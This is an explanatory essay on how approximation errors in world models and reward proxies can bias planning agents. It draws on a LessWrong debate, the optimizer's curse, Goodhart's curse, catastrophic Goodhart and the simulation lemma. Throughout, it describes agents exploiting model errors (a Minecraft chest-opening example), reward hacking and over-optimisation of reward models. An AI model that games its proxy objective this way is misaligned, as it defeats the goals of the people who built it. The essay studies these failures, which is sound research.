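# Imperfect world models and whether approximation error biases optimisation toward a wrong objective

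## The claim and the three parts of a planning agent

A planning agent predicts the results of possible actions and takes the actions whose predicted results score best. Researchers in artificial intelligence build such agents to play games and steer robots, and economists and philosophers often describe people in similar terms. The agent has three parts. Its world model is a learned approximation of how the world responds to actions. Its planner searches for plans whose predicted outcomes score well. Its utility function scores those outcomes, and is usually called a reward function if it scores single steps instead of whole outcomes.

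In any agent that acts outside a toy problem, the world model and the planner are approximate, because no finite body of experience settles every detail of the world and no computer can try every plan. People disagree about whether these errors only make an agent that searches hard less effective, or systematically push it toward an objective that nobody gave it. An error in the utility function does push the agent toward a wrong objective, because the agent uses that function to score its plans, and better planning then makes it achieve more of that objective.

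Jacob Cannell and a pseudonymous commenter, TekhneMakre, argued over the question in November 2022 in the comments on one of Cannell's posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. A little notation makes their exchange easier to follow.

### States, policies and value

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, uses the standard notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward. At each step the world is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. In the video game Minecraft, the state is roughly the landscape, the player's position and health, and the contents of the inventory. The transition model T, the formal version of a world model, gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. T denotes the true model,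 and T̂ denotes the version the agent has learned. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each step. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

Rewards further off count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, and the value of a policy is the discounted total it can expect to collect:

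J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

If every reward were 1, this sum would equal 1/(1 − γ). This quantity, called the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

The same paper also writes value as a sum over all pairs of state and action:

J(π, T) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, if the world follows T. The second form shows where each error enters. A wrong world model distorts only F, and a wrong utility function distorts only R. A weak planner distorts neither, but fails to find the policy with the largest sum. Because the planner compares only the sums, it cannot distinguish the first two errors. For example, the score rises by one whether the world model wrongly predicts a diamond pickaxe or the utility function counts a wooden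 pickaxe as a diamond one.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. People usually raise it against badly chosen utility functions, but J(π, T̂), the value of a policy under the learned model, is also a measure. The planner optimises it in place of J(π, T), the policy's value in the real world.

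Planners differ in when they search. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes three ways an agent can use a learned model. It can look ahead from the present state through a tree of possible actions, train a policy on imagined experience (runs inside the model), or mix imagined steps into the store of real experience from which a policy learns. A single agent may combine these methods. In each, predictions affect the choice of action, so prediction errors can too.

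### A recipe for diamond tools

Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes a way to make advanced AI altruistic. Developers would raise agents in simulated worlds, where the agents would learn one another's values as a by-product of having to predict one another. The developers would then connect those learned values to each agent's own utility function. Cannell describes this step, "in gross simplification", as wiring the predicted values of others into "the utility function module". He adds that finding the right circuits is hard in a network that arranges itself as it learns. TekhneMakre quoted the passage about wiring and objected that they did not know how to make an agent with a clear utility function module in the first place.

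Cannell answered with a worked example, an agent that maximises the number of diamond tools in Minecraft. The recipe starts from MuZero, the game-playing agent of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019): (1) train the agent until its world model has learned the game's dynamics; (2) find the concept of a diamond tool inside that model; (3) write a utility function that counts diamond tools in a predicted state; (4) let the planner search for the plans with the highest predicted count.

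Cannell stipulated that the learned model is perfect, meaning it is functionally equivalent to the game's own physics. With unlimited computation, the planner then finds perfect plans, and no agent in that world could be more competent. The planner may also learn estimates of how promising an action or situation is, but these only save computation. On Cannell's account, nothing the agent learns can cause trouble with the goal, because a person writes the utility function by hand. This doesn't quite follow, since the person writes only the code that counts something, and the thing it counts is a concept from the learned model.

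The recipe's first step also needs amending if it is to describe MuZero. MuZero's designers aimed at value equivalence, which means that planning in the learned model should give the same results as planning in the real environment, whether or not the model reproduces anything else about it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that the training signal for the model's dynamics therefore comes only from future rewards, values and policies, never from future observations. A model trained that way on some other reward doesn't require a diamond-tool concept, so step 2 might find nothing. Training the model to predict observations as well looks like an easy fix. When the same researchers did this with MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate and the agent behaved much as before.

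Step 4 is harder to repair. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that the learned model cannot in general evaluate policies accurately, and that it is least accurate for policies far from those that collected its training data. Swapping in a new utility function makes the planner search for new policies, which takes it to where the model is least reliable, unless the training data already contained many examples of making diamond tools.

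*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent built on something close to the recipe. It learned a world model of Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then trained its policy entirely on play simulated by that model. A human player who tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. In 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%.

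So a learned model good enough to practise in exists, but it is far from Cannell's perfect one. Hafner and colleagues note that items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, and a tool counter would have to read that inventory. The agent's horizon was also shorter than the task suggests. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or some 17 seconds of play at twenty actions a second, whereas experienced human players need about 20 minutes to reach a diamond. A fixed sequence of intermediate tasks made up for the short horizon.

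The goal differs from Cannell's as well. Dreamer 4 learned its reward model from the recordings, and each reward marked a task as done or not done. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes its predecessor's Minecraft environment, where each item earns a reward only once per episode, so a second diamond earns nothing. This limits the reward from a mistaken prediction to that of one diamond at most. A goal that counts diamonds has no such limit, so a single mistake that the agent can repeat may make a plan score higher than every plan whose outcome is predicted accurately.

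### The disagreement

TekhneMakre said they had meant an agent competent enough to transform the world, not one confined to a single game. Such an agent would direct its own learning in new domains, so its old concept of a diamond might no longer fit. Cannell replied that one would repeat the steps in each new domain. He added that moving an agent from simulation to reality is guaranteed to work if the simulation is accurate enough. He thought this was no great obstacle in practice, since a lack of better simulators isn't what is holding back self-driving cars.

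TekhneMakre mainly objected that real domains do not come with a perfect simulation. The differences, they wrote, "will strongly add up when you strongly train an AI" to maximise something that was a good predictor of diamonds in a more restricted domain. The objection depends on how strong the optimisation is, and Goodhart's law suggests why. A weak search mostly considers plans like those the model learned from, where its predictions are reliable, but a powerful search compares a vast number of plans, some of them very strange, and picks the one with the highest predicted score, even if that score is high only because the prediction is wrong.

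Cannell replied that imperfect simulations work fine for people and for existing deep-learning agents. He said TekhneMakre would therefore have to explain how humans can think and steer the future with imperfect world models, and that the explanation would show how an AI can do it too. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks every error in a model ruins the goal. It has less force against the view that errors do more damage as search grows stronger, because the human example is evidence only about search as strong as a human's.

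TekhneMakre had a further doubt. They did not regard a training signal as the same thing as a utility function, and they read the recipe as training a second AI to pursue the first one's concept of predicted diamond. They could not say how goals would be represented inside that second AI or direct its behaviour. Cannell answered that there is only one AI, assembled from a world model, a planning engine and a utility function. If developers can build agents that way, the doubt about hidden goals no longer applies, and the remaining question is about errors in the three parts. Cannell raised this himself, listing three possible sources of error in the real world: an imperfect world model, imperfect planning due to limited computation, and an imperfect utility function. He conceded that the first two are inevitable, but said they need not push an agent into "strong optimization towards the wrong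 utility function", and added that they can't really do so.

The sentence contains two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim, that the errors do not necessarily cause such a bias, is easy to accept because one harmless error is enough to establish it. A single clear counterexample would refute the stronger claim, that the errors cannot cause such a bias. Whether a counterexample exists depends on what "bias towards the wrong utility function" means.

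### Four readings of the claim

Suppose a diamond-tool agent has a correct counter, a strong planner and a world model with one flaw. The model predicts that closing a chest and opening it again doubles the tools inside. The planner's search finds a plan that exploits this error, so the agent puts its only diamond pickaxe in a chest and spends the rest of the game opening and closing the lid.

On the mildest reading, bias means lower performance. The agent ends up with fewer tools than a perfectly informed agent would, so J(π̂, T) is below J(π*, T), where π̂ is the policy it chose and π* is the best one available. Nobody in the exchange denied that this happens. Classical theory mostly addresses this reading, e.g. through the simulation lemma, which bounds how much value an agent can lose by optimising under an imperfect model. The size of that loss doesn't show whether the agent's mistakes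 favour some other objective, because an agent can waste half its time through unrelated mistakes.

Another possible meaning is overestimation. The model predicts thousands of pickaxes and the agent gets one, so J(π̂, T̂) exceeds J(π̂, T). This can happen without any loss of performance. If the model overrates all plans by the same amount, the best plan still ranks first and only the forecast is wrong, though that still matters to anyone who relies on the forecast. Half of Hafner and colleagues' training data consisted of sequences in which the player accomplished one of the tasks, and a model that learned the game's dynamics from those would be trained on too many successful attempts. They therefore trained the dynamics only on the other half, which was sampled uniformly, "to avoid optimistic generations".

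A stronger reading is that the mistakes consistently favour one kind of plan. This requires the model to get rankings wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation as a reversal of rank, in which one policy ranks above another in the learned model but below it in the real world. (When a wrong reward function causes the reversal, it is called reward hacking.) A single reversal does not establish a consistent bias. Suppose a hundred agents learned from different sets of recordings. If each had its own random flaw, one would fiddle with chests, another would dig gravel, and the group as a whole would favour nothing in particular. If they all had the chest flaw, perhaps because chests are rare in every set of recordings, they would all end up at the chest.

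On the strongest reading, the agent competently pursues another goal, serving some other utility function well even when circumstances change or obstacles arise. The chest agent does not obviously qualify. Without the chest, it goes back to mining diamonds, and if it looks inside, finds one pickaxe and corrects its model, it stops repeatedly opening the chest. An agent whose utility function counted lid openings would find another chest and keep opening it, whatever it learned about pickaxes. If the chest agent never corrects its model, though, the two agents may behave alike as long as chests are available, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart. In a related phenomenon, objective robustness, agents earn high reward in training and pursue unintended objectives once deployed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that this can be viewed as exploitation of a training-time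 model of the deployment conditions.

Cannell's phrase "strong optimization towards the wrong utility function" best fits competent pursuit of a wrong objective. TekhneMakre's objection requires only a consistent bias in one direction, since differences that cancel out don't accumulate. Errors in the world model could in principle produce that bias without competent pursuit, in which case Cannell and TekhneMakre would each be partly right.

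## How picking the best-looking plan turns random error into bias

The plan an agent chooses will tend to do worse than its world model predicts, even if the model's errors average zero across all plans. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and a plan is more likely to score highest if the model has overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each option and rank the options by those estimates, so the effect applies to people as much as to machines.

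Let Vᵢ be the true value of plan i and Uᵢ the agent's estimate of it, so that Uᵢ = Vᵢ + Xᵢ, where Xᵢ is the error. An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero. If every estimate is unbiased, then

E[max Uᵢ] ≥ max E[Uᵢ] = max Vᵢ ≥ E[V of the chosen plan]

The highest estimate is never below the estimate of any particular plan, so its average can't be lower, which gives the left-hand inequality. The equality holds because the estimates are unbiased, and the right-hand inequality holds because no choice beats the best plan. The argument applies wherever the errors come from, and the source could be a wrong prediction, a planner's rough guess at what happens beyond the steps it has examined, or a noisy utility function. The errors don't have to be normal or independent, although an error that all plans share causes no overestimate, because it raises or lowers every estimate together.

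The size of the overestimate depends on how many plans the agent compares. Suppose it compares n plans, all with a true value of 0 and independent, normal errors with a standard deviation (s.d.) of 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of n random errors. The chance that all n errors fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one does. This gives an average largest error of 0.85 for 3 plans, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. The average grows slowly after that, reaching only about 4.9 for a million plans.

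Real differences between plans reduce the overestimate, since a plan that is far better than the others can be picked without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values a fixed distance apart. When that distance is one standard deviation of the error, the expected overestimate is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because an error in the original simulation had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

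### Equal noise gives a wrong forecast and a good choice

An overestimate doesn't by itself make the choice worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out that regret, the value lost by not taking the best option, depends on which option the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, illustrates this with a decision tree. An analyst who takes the better-looking option at each decision point and then averages those estimates will overestimate the tree's value, even if each choice was the best one given the evidence.

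More search can improve the choice of plan while making the forecast of its value worse. Suppose the true values of plans vary around 0 with an s.d. of 1, and each estimate has an independent error of the same size. A plan's true value is then, on average, half its estimate. The best-looking of 10 plans has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For the best-looking of 100 plans, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. The larger search finds a better plan on average, but also overestimates it by more. In this case, selection biases the estimate of the chosen plan without directing the agent toward a wrong objective.

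This result assumes that the extra plans are as good, on average, as the ones already under consideration. Suppose instead that an agent has one sound plan with a true value of 1, every other plan has a true value of 0, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the wrong plan about 24% of the time when it compares the sound plan with one other, and about 92% of the time when it compares it with a hundred others. The noise is the same for every plan, but each added plan is another chance for an error that makes a worse plan look best.

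Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured both effects in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, tested them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 test questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Good proposals were also scarce, with only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improving on the current instructions. Hu and Tang prove that if all proposals are equally harmful and the loop tests them on new questions each time, performance drifts downward even though every accepted change scores as an improvement. Such a decline appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the later preregistered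 runs, so it can happen but is not the usual outcome.

### Unequal noise makes the choice lean

A world model is more accurate about some plans than others. For example, the recordings of human players used to train a Minecraft model show thousands of people chopping wood but very few rapidly opening and closing a chest. Suppose an agent compares 10 familiar plans, each with a true value of 1, with 10 novel plans, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates are all unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar plans and 2 for the novel ones.

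The highest familiar estimate averages 1 + 0.1 × 1.54, or about 1.15, and the highest novel estimate averages 2 × 1.54, or about 3.08. The planner picks a novel plan about 96% of the time. Searching harder makes this worse:

| Plans of each kind | Novel plan chosen | Average true value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.04 |

An agent that chose at random would average 0.5, so by the second row, carefully comparing plans is already worse than choosing at random.

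Random errors can push different agents in the same direction. If a hundred agents have the same gaps in their training data but independent errors, about 96 of them will choose a novel plan, though not the same one. The errors cancel in that no particular novel plan is favoured, but the group as a whole is still biased toward plans that the model predicts badly, which is what matters for TekhneMakre's objection. This bias arises even though the utility function contains no preference for such plans. How much harm it does depends on what the poorly modelled plans are like, and it would do little or none if novel plans were on average as good as familiar ones.

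### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* presented to readers of LessWrong. Before looking at the estimates, the agent states a prior, a probability distribution for how good plans generally are. It then combines each estimate with the prior by Bayes' rule and chooses by the result. If the prior and the errors are both normal, this amounts to pulling each estimate toward the prior mean m:

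revised estimate = m + (U − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true values under the prior, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage. If the prior and the error sizes are right, it removes the expected disappointment completely. The revised estimate is the plan's average true value given all the estimates. The planner's choice depends only on those estimates, so learning which plan was chosen adds no further information about its true value.

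If all estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinkage multiplies each estimate's distance from m by the same factor, so it changes the forecast but not the ranking. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which plan ranks first. If the prior in the example above has mean 0 and s.d. 1, shrinkage multiplies familiar estimates by 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and novel ones by 1/5. The best novel estimate drops from 3.08 to about 0.62, while the best familiar one drops only from 1.15 to about 1.14. The planner now picks a novel plan only about 2% of the time. Agents that plan inside learned models often use a cruder version of this idea, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

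Hu and Tang's measurements suggest that shrinking estimates corrects forecasts more easily than it improves decisions. When they estimated the noise from the test results and shrank the winners' measured advantages accordingly, the average advantage came within 0.6 points of the average on unused questions, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. But a rule that accepted changes based on the shrunken estimates did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher.

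### Heavy tails

The errors so far have been normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare, but other kinds of error can behave differently. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. If the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely reason is that one of them is very large, rather than that both are fairly large.

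Suppose plans' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the errors in their estimates follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. Plans estimated at 3 then have an average true value of about 1.0, while those estimated at 10 average about 0.4 and those estimated at 100 only about 0.04. Past a certain point, the better a plan looks, the more likely it is to be an ordinary plan with a very large error. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, about 1.73, the average true value would always be a quarter of the estimate, so plans estimated at 10 would average 2.5.

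Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They model optimisation as keeping only options whose estimate U = V + X exceeds a threshold t, and they ask what happens to the true value V as t rises without limit. Suppose that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, and X has a tail slightly heavier than the definition above requires and sufficiently heavier than the tail of V. Then

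E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

In the limit, selecting for a high score does no better than selecting at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If X instead has a sufficiently light tail, and V is independent of X and has no upper bound, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is critical, and that optimising the measure can be counter-productive when the tail is long.

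Kwa and colleagues study reward models, which developers train on human judgements and then use to improve a language model. Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's choices depart from those of the original model, to try to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. This can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. A policy can raise the probability of outcomes with reward above t to c/t, for some constant c, which adds roughly c to its average reward. As t grows, the change affects ever rarer outcomes and the penalty falls to zero. Some policies can therefore earn arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the original model. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies are in the limit no better than the original. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more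 likely lead to a different policy.

The threshold results concern only the sum of a true value and an error, so they also apply to a planner whose error X is J(π, T̂) − J(π, T), the gap between a policy's value in the learned model and in the real world. It is a separate question whether this error meets their conditions. When Kwa and colleagues had one reward model score 16,000 passages written by a language model, the scores looked approximately normal, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found only small scores. This suggests that reward model scores have light tails, but prediction errors may differ, particularly in a long plan where one mistaken event can repeat many times.

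Light tails also aren't enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with s.d. 1, the error has an s.d. of 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, and all other estimates are exact. Only mediocre options can have large errors, so as the threshold rises, they come to make up nearly all the options that pass. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of the options that pass tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because the noisy options with V near 1 need the smallest errors to pass, but past some point further selection still gains nothing. This is a continuous version of the problem with the familiar and novel plans. It may also be the more realistic worry, since Kwa and colleagues attribute the known harm from over-optimising reward models to dependence between error and utility.

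### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. *Goodhart's Curse* defines it as the tendency of a powerful agent that neutrally optimises a proxy U for true values V to implicitly seek out places where U is higher than V. This requires no malice, because high values of U are more common where U overestimates V. He expects the problem to worsen as agents grow more powerful, because they search more options and find smaller flaws.

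Yudkowsky's numerical example has unequal noise. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent estimates their values with an error s.d. of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, with an error s.d. of $100. He says the agent is likely to pick a bad action, and the probability works out to about 90%.

The mathematics supports part of this. If estimates are unbiased, the agent on average overestimates the option it picks, and the overestimate grows as it searches more options of the same kind. It also chooses noisier classes of options more often than their merits justify. But the agent can overestimate an option and still make an excellent choice, as the case of equal noise shows. More search makes the outcome worse only under further conditions, such as unequal noise, heavy tails or a growing supply of bad options. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has yet set out the exact conditions convincingly,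 and he describes a case with normal distributions in which choosing the highest proxy remains the best strategy. So the stronger idea, that enough optimisation will break any proxy with a small flaw, doesn't follow from the curse alone.

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with values rather than predictions. He distinguishes an agent's formal target from its current estimate of that target, and expects learning to remove many errors in the estimate but none in the target. An error in a world model seems to be the kind that learning can remove.

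### When the prior is wrong

Shrinkage works perfectly only if the agent has the right prior and knows how its errors are distributed. Several commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised this problem, and one asked what prior to use. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that if the prior or the estimated error sizes contain a large flaw somewhere, a search over enough options will find that flaw too.

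The worked example already contains such a flaw. Its prior allowed the true values of novel plans to vary with an s.d. of 1, but all of them were exactly 0. This hardly mattered with 10 plans of each kind. But even with shrinkage, the planner picks a novel plan about 10% of the time when there are 100 of each, and more than 90% of the time when there are 10,000. If the prior were right, 10,000 novel plans would include a few with true values above 3, so the formula treats the highest estimates as partly genuine. Without shrinkage, the planner picks a novel plan most of the time once there are three of each kind, and shrinkage raises that threshold to somewhere above a thousand.

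A mistake about the tails can be worse. In the heavy-tailed example, an agent that knew the s.d. of its errors but assumed they were normal would value a plan with an estimate of 100 at 25, when its average true value is 0.04. An agent that knew the true shape of the errors would choose a plan with an estimate of 3 instead. Bayesian reasoning can therefore handle heavy tails, but an agent that assumes the wrong tails can choose badly, and extreme errors are rare enough that it may have seen few of them. A prior can also be too narrow or too pessimistic about novelty, in which case the agent sticks to familiar plans and misses better ones. That mistake also reduces performance, but it steers the agent away from the plans whose outcomes its model predicts least accurately.

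Shrinkage can introduce errors of its own. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies predictive models that organisations use both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. Flexible models rely on regularisation, which pulls predictions toward zero where data are sparse. This makes a terrible option look average if it has rarely been tried, so an optimiser can wrongly choose it. Training a second model on separate data to check the first model's choices removes errors due to chance, but the two models can share a systematic bias. The paper also simulates the assignment of refugees to cities, using data built so that no policy could beat random assignment. A standard method that used one model both to choose and to evaluate the assignments still estimated employment gains of about 60%.

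Abram Demski, who had earlier claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats this form of Goodhart's law, withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argues that a weighted mixture of roughly right hypotheses is itself only roughly right, and may fail under enough optimisation just as each hypothesis would. Strong guarantees for Bayesian learning usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, and an agent that is a small part of a complicated world can't count on that. He thinks calibration helps more. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically adjusting them up or down according to their size, and an agent that learns from experience won't go on accepting estimates that have repeatedly proved too high. But calibration comes from comparing estimates with results, and the agent has few results for extreme estimates. *AISC team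 report*, from a research camp on AI safety, adds that the best-looking actions are usually unlike those the agent's designers have data about, so the agent must rely on its prior where it has had the least chance to test it.

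## How errors in predicted consequences change which plan looks best

When a planner scores a plan with a world model, the error in the score comes from the model's single-step predictions. Each prediction starts from the state the previous one predicted, so a small error per step can grow into a large error in the plan's score.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how prediction errors can change which plan looks best in a simple video game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at three targets. Each bullet costs one point, hitting a target earns ten, and hitting its bullseye earns ten more. The bullseyes slide back and forth, and a single image doesn't reveal which way they are moving. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, so it can't reliably predict where the bullseyes will be.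 It could still predict everything else perfectly, and an agent could score well without hitting the bullseyes.

Yet the model with the smallest possible one-step error is essentially useless for planning. When it misplaces a bullseye, it produces an image that never appears in the real game or in its training data. Its next prediction contains more errors, and within a few steps the targets are likely to vanish from the imagined game. Talvitie describes another model of the same type that makes the same mistakes about real images but predicts sensibly from its own flawed ones, and this model remains useful. One-step accuracy on real images therefore doesn't determine how useful a model is for planning.

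Talvitie's remedy is to run the model alongside the game and train it to predict the game's next image from its own flawed prediction of the current one. This suits deterministic games, but in a game of chance it can penalise even a perfect model. If the real coin lands heads and the model's simulated coin lands tails, the difference counts as a mistake.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the classical limit on how much damage such errors can do, which they called the simulation lemma. If each transition probability and each reward in the model is accurate enough, every policy's value in the model is within ε of its real value. The permitted error is proportional to the square of ε/(N·L·G), where N is the number of states, L the number of steps ahead and G the largest total reward possible over those steps.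 The permitted error is small, but it shrinks polynomially rather than exponentially as the plan gets longer.

Later versions measure the model's error by total variation distance, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a chest really opens every time and the model predicts that it sticks 1% of the time, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The usual form of the lemma is then

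|J(π, T) − J(π, T̂)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The bound grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, because a longer plan has more steps at which to go wrong and each mistake can spoil more of the steps that follow. (An error of δ in each step's reward shifts value by at most δ/(1 − γ), which grows only in proportion to the horizon.)

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound overcounts. Its proof adds a fresh δ of misplaced probability at every step, so with δ = 0.01 it has misplaced 200% of the probability after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and the real world agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With δ = 0.01, that is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Only the probability outside the overlap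 can contribute to the error, and it contributes at most 1 per step. Adding up the steps gives

|J(π, T) − J(π, T̂)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) = γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

The bound cannot be made smaller, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose an agent is in a state that actually gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a chance δ per step of falling into a state that gives no reward forever. The model's error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − δ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the real value is 100 and the predicted value is about 50.

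The table compares the two bounds for an error of 1% per step.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 333 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

The last row uses the horizon of Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent. At that horizon, the older bound allows an error more than three times the highest possible value, so it excludes no possible error. The tight bound excludes only errors larger than 77% of that value.

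The guarantee is also hard to use with a learned model, because δ is the model's largest error anywhere. If a model is wrong about only one chest, δ is its error on that chest. For Talvitie's model, δ is the error in its worst prediction, which it makes from an image that never appears in the real game. The bound scales with the range of the rewards, so it is not finite for a reward that counts diamonds without limit.

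### From wrong scores to lost value

The simulation lemma compares one policy's value in two models. The planner's loss is a different quantity, the real value of the best policy π* minus that of the policy π̂ that the planner chose. It splits into three parts:

J(π*, T) − J(π̂, T) = [J(π*, T) − J(π*, T̂)] + [J(π*, T̂) − J(π̂, T̂)] + [J(π̂, T̂) − J(π̂, T)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the value of the chosen policy, π̂. The middle bracket can't be positive if π̂ is the best policy in the model. The loss is therefore at most twice the bound on value error, as Lobel and Parr point out. With δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.7 out of a possible 10 at a horizon of 10 steps, but the limit rises to 99.5 out of a possible 100 at a horizon of 100.

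### Why almost any wrong model reverses some ranking

A limit on the size of the loss leaves open whether a wrong model changes the order of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies both

J(π, T) > J(π′, T) and J(π′, T̂) > J(π, T̂)

Its main theorem is that almost any two models disagree about the order of at least one pair of policies. The exceptions are pairs that include a trivial model, which gives every available policy the same value, and pairs of equivalent models, which rank all the policies identically. The theorem requires the set of available policies to contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough amount.

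The proof uses gradients. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and the gradient of its value shows how fast that value changes with each probability. Suppose an agent can adjust two probabilities, p and q. The true value rises by 3 per unit of p and by 1 per unit of q, but the learned model predicts rises of 1 and 3. The model correctly predicts that raising either probability helps, but it misjudges which helps more. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.01 increases the true value by 0.02 and lowers the predicted value by 0.02, so the policies before and after this change form a reversed pair.

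An adjustment like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, even if the angle between them is tiny. To avoid reversals, the gradients would have to point the same way throughout the open set. In that case the two models turn out to be equivalent, for the following reasons:

1. Value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. Functions of this kind are so rigid that if the gradients line up in a small region, they line up everywhere.
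2. The policies with any given true value form a connected set, so one can move between any two of them without changing the true value. The predicted value doesn't change along the way either, because its gradient points in the same direction.
3. The predicted value therefore depends only on the true value, and it rises when the true value rises. The two rankings are the same.

Reversals can also occur among near-optimal policies. Value changes smoothly with the policy, so the set of policies within, say, 0.01 of the best possible value contains an open set, and the theorem applies to it. The theorem also applies to policies that take one action at least 99% of the time in every state. However, a reversal between two policies that are both within 0.01 of the best loses at most 0.01 in true value.

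### Finite sets of policies

The theorem does not apply to a planner that chooses from a fixed, finite list of policies, because such a list contains no open set. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, for any reward function there is another that ranks a finite set of policies differently without reversing any pair. The proof gradually changes the reward function into its negative, which would reverse every pair. Just before the first reversal, the changed reward function ties at least two policies that the original ranked differently, but it reverses no pair.

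This proof doesn't carry over to transition models, because probabilities can't be negated as reward functions can, and value isn't a linear function of the transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with two states and three policies in which the guarantee fails. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The agent may start in either state, so every transition model ranks the third policy between the other two. The guarantee requires a model that changes the ranking without reversing any pair, and here no model changes the ranking at all. The example therefore doesn't show that any model is dangerous, and the paper leaves open whether some other condition would make a finite set of policies safe.

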